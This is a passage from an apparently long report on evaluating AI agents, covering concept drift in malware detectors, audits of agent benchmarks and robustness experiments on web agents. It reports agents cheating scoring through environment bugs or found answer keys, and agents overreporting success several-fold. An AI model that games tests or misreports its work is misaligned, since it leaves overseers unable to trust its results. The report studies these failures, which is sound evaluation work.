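That is the right choice for scoring a detector, but it makes simulated updates look too good. A simulation of retraining in June 2016 on the apps from May uses final verdicts, some of which the antivirus companies may not have reached until 2017. A stricter test would record when each label became available and withhold it until then. The airline could do this easily because its records show the date of every appeal and reversed payment.

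Researchers also tend to leave out cases on which experts disagree. Kan and colleagues treated an app as harmless if no antivirus program flagged it and as malware if four or more did, and they dropped the apps in between, about 9% of the archive. They did this for fairness, because earlier detectors had used different thresholds. But a detector in use has to classify those apps too, and they are probably among the hardest. The airline would have the same problem if it removed from its test every refund on which two members of staff disagreed.

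The dates in a dataset can be wrong. Kan and colleagues checked theirs against a second source for about 25,000 apps and found no mismatch in the period they studied. But Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, discarded roughly 10% of their Windows samples because the date inside the file conflicted with the date when it was first submitted for scanning.

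### Can software tell when to update?

A drift detector monitors a deployed model and raises an alarm when conditions have changed enough to matter. The most common type tracks the model's error rate, which is of limited use against malware because it requires correct answers immediately, as Kalný and colleagues point out. Detectors that monitor only the inputs don't have to wait for correct answers, but they cannot establish whether accuracy has fallen, for the reasons Garg and colleagues proved.

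Kalný and colleagues trained a small decision tree on each period's files and measured how far its rules differed from those of the period before. They reasoned that a large change in the rules might mean accuracy was about to drop. They tested pairs drawn from six malware families, and no method was best for every pair. Only one configuration, which compared the importance of features across two-month windows, tracked loss of accuracy in the expected direction for all pairs. They tried many configurations, so this one could have done well partly by luck. The method also has to wait for labels, because the trees need labelled files from each period.

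Retraining the model may not be an adequate response to an alarm. Kalný and colleagues summarise another study by Ceschin's group, which retrained the classifier and also reselected the app features it used. Compared with retraining alone, this improved F1 by about 22% on one Android archive and 9% on another. For an agent, the counterpart would be to change both the model and what it can look up.

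### What updates buy, and what they cost

Kan and colleagues compared several ways to keep a detector current over the same four years. They retrained it each month on every new app, or used active learning, in which people label only the apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence. They also tried rejection, in which apps with uncertain classifications are left for an analyst.

| Strategy over 48 months | Apps to label | Apps set aside (Drebin / DeepDrebin) | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
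|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% a month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Active learning, 25% a month | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Retraining on everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Rejection only | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, gives nearly half the improvement of labelling all of them. Labelling them all would mean about 138 apps a day, and by one estimate an average company can label 80. Even with every app labelled, neither detector quite gets back to its score on the random split.

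Active learning selects cases for labeling when the model's confidence is low, so it will not find mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, such as the refund agent's cash payments after the voucher rule.

Rejection needs no labels in advance, but someone still has to deal with the rejected apps, which made up 15% of the total for Drebin and 17% for DeepDrebin. The score also excludes these apps, so part of the gain comes from not classifying the difficult ones.

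More recent work tries to combine these strategies. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a detector by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. The detector labels each app "malware" or "harmless", or refers it to an analyst. The penalty for a needless referral is ten times the reward for the correct verdict, and the reward for a justified referral is a tenth of the penalty it avoided. Analysts' labels for the referred apps can then be used for retraining. McFadden and colleagues call the system an agent, but this report treats it as a classifier because it makes one decision per app and then moves on to an unrelated app.

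They tested it in time order on the apps from 2014 to 2018 and on 159,839 newer ones from 2021 to 2023, using two ways of describing an app's features. Without referrals or updates, its AUT was on average 5.2 points (out of 100) higher than the best existing detector's. The four results ranged from 3.7 points lower to 10.5 points higher. The largest gain came in a setting where the best existing detector scored only 34 points, which left plenty of room for improvement.

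The advantage also shrinks once people supply labels. In the tests of active learning without referrals, the new detector led by an average of 5.4 points with 50 newly labelled apps a month, but was slightly behind with 400. Each setting had only one run, so it is hard to tell how much of any single difference is chance. The results support the method fairly well where labels are scarce, but only weakly elsewhere.

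Another way to save effort is to update only when something has changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared models that were never retrained, retrained on every batch of 50 files, or retrained only after an alarm. With one type of neural network, average accuracy was 82% without retraining and 97% with constant retraining. Retraining on alarms from a detector that tracks how the files cluster gave 95%, with over 58% fewer models to train. In an earlier study of this detector, summarised by Kalný and colleagues, it saved about 40% of the training and came within 0.5% of the accuracy of constant retraining, so users can trade some accuracy for less training.

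These figures are closer to a best case than a forecast. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned their models on the test data, and they say the result is an upper bound on performance. The task was to tell one malware family from another, which is not what a deployed detector does, and the drift detector ran on files that someone had already sorted by family. Each updated model also learned from 30 labelled files that came just before its 20 test files, which assumes that labels are available immediately.

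The study also breaks TESSERACT's rule about a shared time window. One family's files came from successively later years, while the other family was always represented by its 50 oldest files, so a retrained model could score well partly by telling new files from old. Some of the dates must also be wrong, because the earliest Android sample is dated 1 January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale.

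### Time order for language-model agents

For a language model, the obvious place to divide the archive is the training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. Only tasks from before the cutoff can be contaminated. The scaffold needs a cutoff too, because if the developer rewrote the agent's instructions in June after reading its failures from May, the tasks from May are no longer a fair test. An agent with web search can also find information written after the date of the task, which is temporal leakage through a tool.

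A model may score lower on newer tasks because its knowledge is out of date or because the tasks are harder. Testing a second model with a later training cutoff helps to separate these explanations. Suppose model A's training data end in February and model B's in August, and both attempt public coding problems from January and June. A's score falls from 80% to 65%, while B's falls from 85% to 83%. B could have seen both sets, so its 2-point drop suggests that the June problems are slightly harder. The other 13 points of A's drop would then be related to the cutoff, assuming B saw the June problems as thoroughly as the January ones. That assumption is doubtful, because people keep writing about a month's problems long after the month ends.

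Those 13 points still have two possible explanations. A may have memorised answers to the January problems, which would have made its old score too high. Or the June problems may depend on a software library that changed in April, which would make A's knowledge out of date. A tester can check by giving A the library's current documentation. If the score recovers, outdated knowledge was the cause, and the remedy is to let the agent look things up. If it stays at 65%, memorised answers become the more likely explanation.

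Longer tasks are harder to replay than single decisions. To replay an old refund request, an airline needs the booking and the fare rules as they stood at the time, and few companies keep both. It also needs the customer's replies, but the archived replies answer questions that staff asked, and the agent may ask different ones. Replay in time order therefore works best for decisions that the agent can make from the customer's first message and the stored records.

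## Audits of benchmarks: faulty data and mistaken assumptions

A re-test on old cases gives a wrong result if the answers stored with those cases are wrong. Researchers audit benchmarks to find such errors. Experts solve a sample of tasks or grade agents' finished work by hand, then compare their answers or grades with the benchmark's. They also read the scoring code to see what it accepts and rejects, and look for leaked answers, for example by checking whether a model can reproduce the official solution.

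When an expert's judgment of a run differs from the benchmark's result, the auditor has to work out which is wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sets out a procedure for failed runs. The auditor first checks whether the agent clearly broke a written rule, in which case the failure is the agent's own. If the rules are ambiguous, the auditor gives the agent the benefit of the doubt and then checks whether it reasonably followed the user's instructions. Because the procedure skips runs that passed, it can find only faults that lower a score.

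### Faults in both directions

Let s be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, a the share of good results that the scoring rejects, and b the share of bad results that it accepts. Then

measured score = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

Suppose a benchmark fails 10% of good results and passes 10% of bad ones. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks then scores 74%, and one that completes 20% scores 26%, so the difference between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. This assumes that both error rates are the same for both agents. If an agent has learned to produce bad results that pass, the benchmark will pass a larger share of its bad results.

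*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find such faults. The checklist mainly covers whether solving a task requires the ability being tested, and whether the score correctly shows that the agent solved it. One of the paper's examples is τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test that counted some empty responses as successes. This can happen when the agent should refuse a request, because an agent that does nothing leaves a booking unchanged, just like one that read the rules and refused.

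### Errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records following a written policy. Its airline tasks resemble those of the invented refund desk. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key and ambiguous instructions.

Not all of the faulty tasks lowered scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for all 50 tasks. The highest score with its general-purpose scaffold was 56%, or 28 passes, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only 26 tasks were sound, so at least two of those passes were on faulty tasks.

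*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 clean ones. Every agent was more accurate on the clean tasks, and the agents' confidence was better calibrated, meaning that it matched their success rates more closely. In a hypothetical example, an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and passes 20 of the 26 clean tasks but only 6 of the 24 faulty ones. Its success rate on the full set is 52%, so it looks overconfident by 28 points. On the clean tasks its success rate is 77%, and the gap is 3 points.

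Consistency between runs did not reliably improve. One likely reason is that a wrong answer key marks the same correct action as a failure in every run, which produces consistent results.

Removing the faulty tasks makes the results less precise. With 26 tasks, the margin of error on a 77% success rate is about 16 points. Removing ambiguous requests also makes the test less like real customer service, where people often don't say which booking they mean. A better remedy is to keep such requests and score the agent on whether it asks for clarification. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in a benchmark of 201 tasks, 45 of them ambiguous. In one example, the user asks the agent to forward an email from Alice, who has sent two with the same subject. Forwarding either without asking counts as an error.

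### How auditors chose their samples

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before programmers dealt with it. The agent succeeds if its change passes hidden tests of the new behaviour and of the functions that should still work. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to filter out those with bad tests or unclear descriptions.

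Many faults remained, as OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they flagged. They found serious faults in at least 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that a correct solution need not share. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution with a different name fails.
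- In 26, the tests checked for something the description left out. One problem describes a single bug, but the tests cover three.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems on which o3 had difficulty. Tests that reject correct solutions make problems hard to pass, so they will be far more common in a sample of hard problems than in a random sample. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, mainly because problems with lax tests are easy to pass, so most of them would be among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

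OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer coding tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and only those received a closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Panels of five engineers per task judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, which doesn't count any faults the filter missed.

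A model can pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right, at most 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes came from broken tasks. For about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), the engineers' most common choice for the main fault was lax tests. Even if the model passed all 69, lax tests don't readily explain at least 36 of its passes on broken tasks. The model may have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the solutions in training.

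Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, audited all of FrontierMath, a set of 350 difficult mathematics problems that models can run Python code to work on. In May 2026, Epoch reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). These make up 42% of the original set. After the update, scores were higher across the board but models' rankings stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

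| Benchmark | Tasks examined | How auditors chose them | Faulty tasks | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 50 of 50 | All tasks | 24 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | o3 did not solve them consistently | At least 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1%, plus any the filter missed |
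| FrontierMath | 350 of 350 | All problems | 147 | 42% |

The last column can't be used to rank the benchmarks by quality, because the auditors looked for different things and had different standards for what counts as a fault. It is also a poor guide to benchmarks in general, since people are more likely to audit benchmarks they suspect are faulty.

### Contamination, shortcuts and tuning to the test

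Even when a benchmark's answer key is correct, people can misinterpret a score. They may assume that the agent had not seen the answers, that it could pass only by doing the task, or that it would do as well on tasks its developer had not used to improve it.

*Contamination* undermines the assumption that the answers were new to the agent. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that the software may have gained such a parameter around version 4.1.

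OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the official fix and could have given parts of it away, so OpenAI used another model to check for such hints. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This is good evidence that they had seen some of the problems in training, but it does not show how many points that added to their scores.

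Contamination raises an agent's score, while overly strict tests lower it. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated agent could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit, 80.9%, could have come from an excellent agent held back by bad tests or from a weaker agent that remembered some of the answers. Testing on problems written after the training cutoff would help distinguish these cases, but it would not repair the tests.

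*Shortcuts* let an agent pass a test without doing the task. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch's finding that critical bugs in test environments sometimes let agents cheat the scoring. An agent with web access may also find the original data set, or pages that reprint parts of a problem. The refund agent could likewise find the answers if the developer had left the answer key in a folder it can read. It would then score well but fail with its first real customer. An auditor can often find a shortcut by reading the agent's log, which shows the files and pages the agent opened.

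*Tuning to the test* can inflate a score without any leak. Suppose the airline's developer writes 20 versions of the agent's instructions, tries each on the same 200 tasks and keeps the best. If every version has a true success rate of 85% and their results vary independently, the best will score about 90% by luck. In practice the versions would tend to fail on the same tasks, so the effect would be smaller. The developer can avoid this inflation by setting some tasks aside and using them only once, to score the chosen version.

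Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold, although people tend to treat them as a property of the model. According to The Decoder, Epoch found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores also improved significantly when Epoch upgraded its own scaffold, test environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model can process) in February 2026, according to the changelog on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. A company that deploys the same model in a weaker scaffold should not expect the published score.

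### Construct validity: would anyone accept the code?

Construct validity depends on both the test and what people claim it measures. SWE-bench Verified measures whether code passes certain tests, but readers often take the score to mean that an agent can resolve the same share of real software problems. In a real project, the people who maintain the software read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the main version.

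METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares passing SWE-bench's tests with being accepted by a project's maintainers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of these.

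METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to solve the problem.

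Only the last two reasons are faults in the tests. Even automated tests that check the code's behavior perfectly could pass code that is too untidy for a project to accept. The score would then be a valid measure of whether the code works, but not of whether a project can use it.

The effect on forecasts can be large. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes by the automated tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. METR found only weak evidence that models were also improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard.

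The study does not show that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the code. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The 24-point gap is therefore specific to these models and this procedure, and one round of feedback might close much of it.

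In a small check of changes that the automated tests had rejected, METR found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI looked at problems chosen for their difficulty and METR's check was too small to establish a rate. Even if the 27 problems had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The checks also counted different things, since METR's would miss a problem with faulty tests if the agent's solution was bad too.

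Construct validity is also weak when a score covers the requested result but ignores what else the agent did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to move a meeting to 11 a.m. The agent moves it but also, without being asked, sends new invitations to people outside the company. A score that checks only the meeting time would count this as a success. The refund agent could likewise pay the correct refund but also cancel the customer's return flight.

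### Faulty data after launch

Developers can correct a benchmark's data once and then leave it alone. A deployed agent reads live records, and new errors enter them every day. The airline's agent might meet three kinds of data-quality failure:

- *Missing fields.* The fare class is blank on bookings from a partner's website, and the agent treats those tickets as non-refundable.
- *Stale records.* The airline cancelled a flight an hour ago, but the agent reads a stored copy of the schedule that still lists it as on time. It refuses a refund that the customer is owed.
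- *Malformed tool output.* The booking system times out and returns an empty list. The agent tells the customer that there is no such booking.

In each case the agent may follow the rules and still give the wrong answer. A better model would help only if it detected the problem, for instance by treating an empty list as a possible error and searching again.

The connection to the model can also be faulty. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6, a model that many companies host, scored around 80% on a set of science questions through some providers and below 40% through others. Causes include empty or cut-off replies and settings that providers did not pass on correctly. MiniMax, an AI developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own connection and standard ones.

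Whether to count such errors depends on what the score is for. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, 8 of 48 attempts ran into connection errors, and most of these were counted as wrong answers, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page. Someone measuring the model's mathematical ability would prefer to repeat those attempts. The airline should count such errors, because a customer whose request fails still has no refund. It should also record how often fields are blank, how old the records are and how many tool calls fail, so that staff can tell temporary problems in the booking system from a decline in the agent's performance.

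An audit cannot show how an accurate score would change in deployment. Suppose the airline corrects the ten wrong answers in its test and finds no leaks or shortcuts. The agent's score of 85% is then accurate for 200 tidy messages under the old fare rules. The audit cannot show whether the score would fall to 80% or 50% if customers wrote less clearly or the booking system changed its format, because the agent was never tested under those conditions. To find out, the developer has to run the agent again under those conditions.

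## Experiments that change an agent's conditions one at a time

The simplest way to run an agent under new conditions is to change one condition and keep the rest fixed. Such a change is called a perturbation, and it alters the instructions, tools or environment but not the task. Suppose the airline's staff rewrite the 200 test messages the way customers write, but keep the bookings, fare rules and correct answers the same. Any real difference in the success rate then comes from the wording.

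The comparison has to allow for chance, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose the refund agent passes 170 tasks with the tidy messages and 156 with the messy ones. With the messy messages, it fails 24 tasks that it had passed and passes 10 that it had failed. If the wording made no difference, each of those 34 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur about one time in 40. So the wording probably matters. A second run with the tidy messages would show how many results change when the conditions stay the same.

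### A study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after the faulty ones were removed, and GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. People typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly.

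The researchers varied the conditions in four ways:

- *Repetition.* The agent attempted each task five times with the same instructions.
- *Paraphrase.* GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five new versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same meaning.
- *Faults.* Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
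- *Format changes.* The tools returned the same information in a different form. For instance, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

For the last three, they measured robustness as accuracy under the new condition divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, and used GPT-4o to check the logs for broken rules.

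### Measuring consistency

Repeated runs reveal something that average accuracy hides. If p is the share of runs in which an agent passes a task, Rabanser and colleagues define its outcome consistency on that task as (2p − 1)², and then average over tasks. The result is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Here is the calculation for three tasks:

| Task | Passes in five runs | Success rate | Consistency |
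|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.467 |

Another agent might always pass the same four of five tasks and always fail the fifth. Its accuracy would also be 0.8, but its consistency would be 1. The airline could identify the kind of task this agent fails and assign it to staff. With the agent in the table, the airline would not know which requests to reassign.

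Five runs are few for this measure, and erratic agents look somewhat more consistent than they are as a result. An agent with exactly a 50% chance of passing each task should score 0, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly into passes and failures.

Consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent with average accuracy a can't have a consistency score below (2a − 1)², so an agent that is right 95% of the time must score at least 0.81, and so must one that is right 5% of the time, because it nearly always fails. This complicates the study's finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. But some smaller models may have scored well by failing the same tasks every time. The researchers offer a similar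 explanation for models that became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

### At least one success, or success every time

Two other measures make the same contrast in a form that is easier to apply. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

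If an agent passes each attempt at any task with probability 0.8, independently of its other attempts, its pass@5 is 99.97% and its pass^5 is 33%. An agent that always passes four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth has the same average accuracy, but scores 80% on both measures.

Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on whether anybody can check the results before they take effect. A programmer can let a coding agent try five times and keep the version that passes the tests, so pass@k is a fair guide to the agent's usefulness if the tests are good. The airline can't do this with refunds, because the first attempt pays out the money. It should care more about pass^k, which for k = 5 is the chance that five customers with the same problem all get the right answer.

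### What improved in two years

Rabanser and colleagues' reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Progress was slow partly because two-ninths of the reliability score comes from performance under faults and format changes, where most models were already close to the maximum. Outcome consistency had room to improve but stayed low even in the newest models. From run to run, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but carry them out in different orders.

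Paraphrases hurt performance more than faults did. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the wording changed, but on GAIA several models lost a lot. The researchers think this is because an airline agent has only a few sensible tool calls to choose from, so a slight misreading often still leads to the right one. On the open web, it can lead to a completely different search. Another possible explanation is that some paraphrases changed the question. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, then removed formatting debris and very short outputs, but this would not catch a paraphrase that left out a date.

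Recent models gave better-calibrated confidence ratings, especially Anthropic's Claude models. But even a well-calibrated agent may be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the airline choose which answers to check. The ability to tell successes from failures did not noticeably improve on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. It improved in recent models on τ-bench, but for most of the 15 models, setting aside the least confident answers worked no better than setting aside answers at random. Nearly all 15 were also badly overconfident on τ-bench.

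Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues left these results out of the reliability score so that a good average could not hide a rare but very serious mistake.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and only 26 airline tasks. A language model judged the rule violations and may have misjudged some of them. The researchers set the temperature to zero for the models that allowed it, which makes a model choose its most probable next word. Companies often use a higher temperature, so their agents may be less consistent than these. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, didn't allow the change and ran on their default settings. A difference in consistency between reasoning models and the others could therefore come partly from the settings.

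### Does a capable enough agent need a separate test of reliability?

One objection is that separate tests of reliability are wasted effort if models keep getting more accurate, because reliability will improve as well. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be 100% confident in every answer without ever being wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that the argument holds for agents with perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two with the same accuracy can behave very differently. For example, one might always fail on the same tasks, which its developer can identify and exclude, while the other fails on a different set each time.

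The strength of this reply depends on the agent's accuracy, as the formula for the lowest possible consistency shows. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. The range narrows to 0.81 to 1 at 95% accuracy, and to 0.96 to 1 at 99%. The objection is therefore weak for today's agents on hard tasks and gets stronger as accuracy approaches 100%. The objection also applies only to the conditions of the test. An agent that gets 99% of tidy messages right could still do badly on messy ones.

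How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. A programmer who reads every suggestion can tolerate an agent that is wrong 10% of the time in unpredictable ways, but an airline that lets an agent pay refunds without review can't.

### Why the faults did so little harm

The experiment that produced the near-perfect scores under faults was much milder than its 20% chance of a fault at every tool call suggests. In the published code, when a fault occurs, the code itself retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls.

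In a task with ten tool calls, the agent would therefore have about a 19% chance of encountering an error. If every error ruined the task, accuracy would fall by only about a fifth. The scores were higher than they would be in that case, so the agents recovered from many errors, but the test was mild.

About 90% of the faults also come with an error message, such as a timeout or a notice that the agent has made too many requests. The rest are truncated, malformed or empty replies, which affect roughly one call in 500 after the retries. These are the faults that would lead the refund agent to tell a customer that there is no such booking. The study provides little evidence about them because they were so rare.

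### Websites from six eras

Ishmam and Marino tested a larger change, a complete redesign. Their three websites imitate an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, and each has six versions. Some of the oldest versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, and one of the modern versions has pop-up advertisements. They used 128 of the benchmark's 231 goals for training and the other 103 for testing.

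They gave agents each page either as text (its underlying code, or a simplified outline of it) or as a picture. They also fine-tuned some models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of successful work on these sites. The table gives success rates in per cent for two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with version 1 the oldest design:

| Model and input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
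|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, screenshot with labelled elements | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, page outline, not fine-tuned | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, fine-tuned on version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, fine-tuned on versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

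Each figure comes from three runs of 103 goals. With that sample size and success rates near 20%, chance alone could produce a gap of about six points between the best and worst of six equally difficult versions. So the first and third rows are only weak evidence that a redesign harms an agent that reads the page as text.

The second and fourth rows are much stronger evidence of fragility. The first two rows use the same model, and its success rate varied by 19 points between versions when it worked from labelled screenshots. The model fine-tuned on the oldest design did worse as designs became more modern, and on version 5 it succeeded about half as often as it had without fine-tuning. The airline would be in a similar position if it trained an agent on recordings of staff using the current booking system and then replaced that system.

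Fine-tuning on five versions seems to solve the problem, since the model did almost as well on version 6, which it had not seen, as on the others. But some of the gain probably comes from the amount of data rather than its variety. The model had about five times as many training examples as the one fine-tuned on a single version, and Ishmam and Marino found that this kind of training improves steadily with more examples. Version 6 was also a favourable test, because the model without fine-tuning did best on it.

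People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version. The agents scored so far below this that something other than the redesign must have caused most of their failures.

### When a click stops working as usual

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to the pages, but one of these changes could alter what an action does. They built ten imitation websites, including a shop, a calendar and a ride-hailing service, and gave eight models 149 tasks on them. Each task has several checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, and the score is the share of checkpoints passed. The agents saw a screenshot and the page's code.

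| Condition | What changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Noise | The page's code contains decoys and broken-up text | 50% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46% |
| Chaotic layout | Elements change size, angle and position | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43% |
| New click rule, with notice | Some buttons need a double click, and the page mentions it | 31% |
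| New click rule, without notice | Some buttons need a double click | 26% |

Four of the changes lowered the agents' scores by 4 to 11 points. The new click rule halved their scores when the page didn't mention it. Computer science graduate students completed every task in every condition, and the new rule added less than one step to their average of seven.

Without the notice, the new click rule is a small case of concept drift, like the airline's voucher rule. The first click only selects the button. The students worked out the rule from that, but many agents kept clicking. In 96% of runs under this rule, the agent performed the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% in the clean condition, and one agent repeated an action 92 times.

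Agents had a limit of 100 steps, and under the unannounced rule the models used between 82 and 98 on average. A higher limit might have let some finish, but the long repetitions suggest that many would have wasted the extra steps too.

Notices helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 10 points higher when the page mentioned the new rule, while GLM-4.6V gained only 0.3 points. Announcing a rule on the page does not ensure that an agent will follow it, so a company that changes its booking system should test whether its agent does.

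Agents were also bad at noticing their own failures. In the worst case, under a new click rule, they reported success on 5.3 times as many tasks as they had completed. A manager who relied on the agents' reports to count completed tasks could miss most of the decline.

### Changing a single control

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) is a more precise tool than a complete redesign. It has 65 tasks for Russian-language imitation websites and 87 variants of them. In 82 of the variants, exactly one feature of the page differs from the original. In a hotel task, for example, the agent might have to pick a date from a pop-up calendar in one version and type it in another. The instructions and the conditions for success stay the same.

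Separate scores for originals and variants have not been published, so there is no evidence yet of how much a single control matters. Any comparison will have to match each variant with its own original. Hotel tasks make up 37 of the 87 variants but only 8 of the 65 originals, so the difference between the two groups' plain averages would mostly reflect how hard hotel bookings are.

The results that Emelyanov and colleagues did publish concern a different condition, the scaffold. They ran several models in more than one scaffold on all 152 tasks. A website's own record of events decided whether the agent had succeeded:

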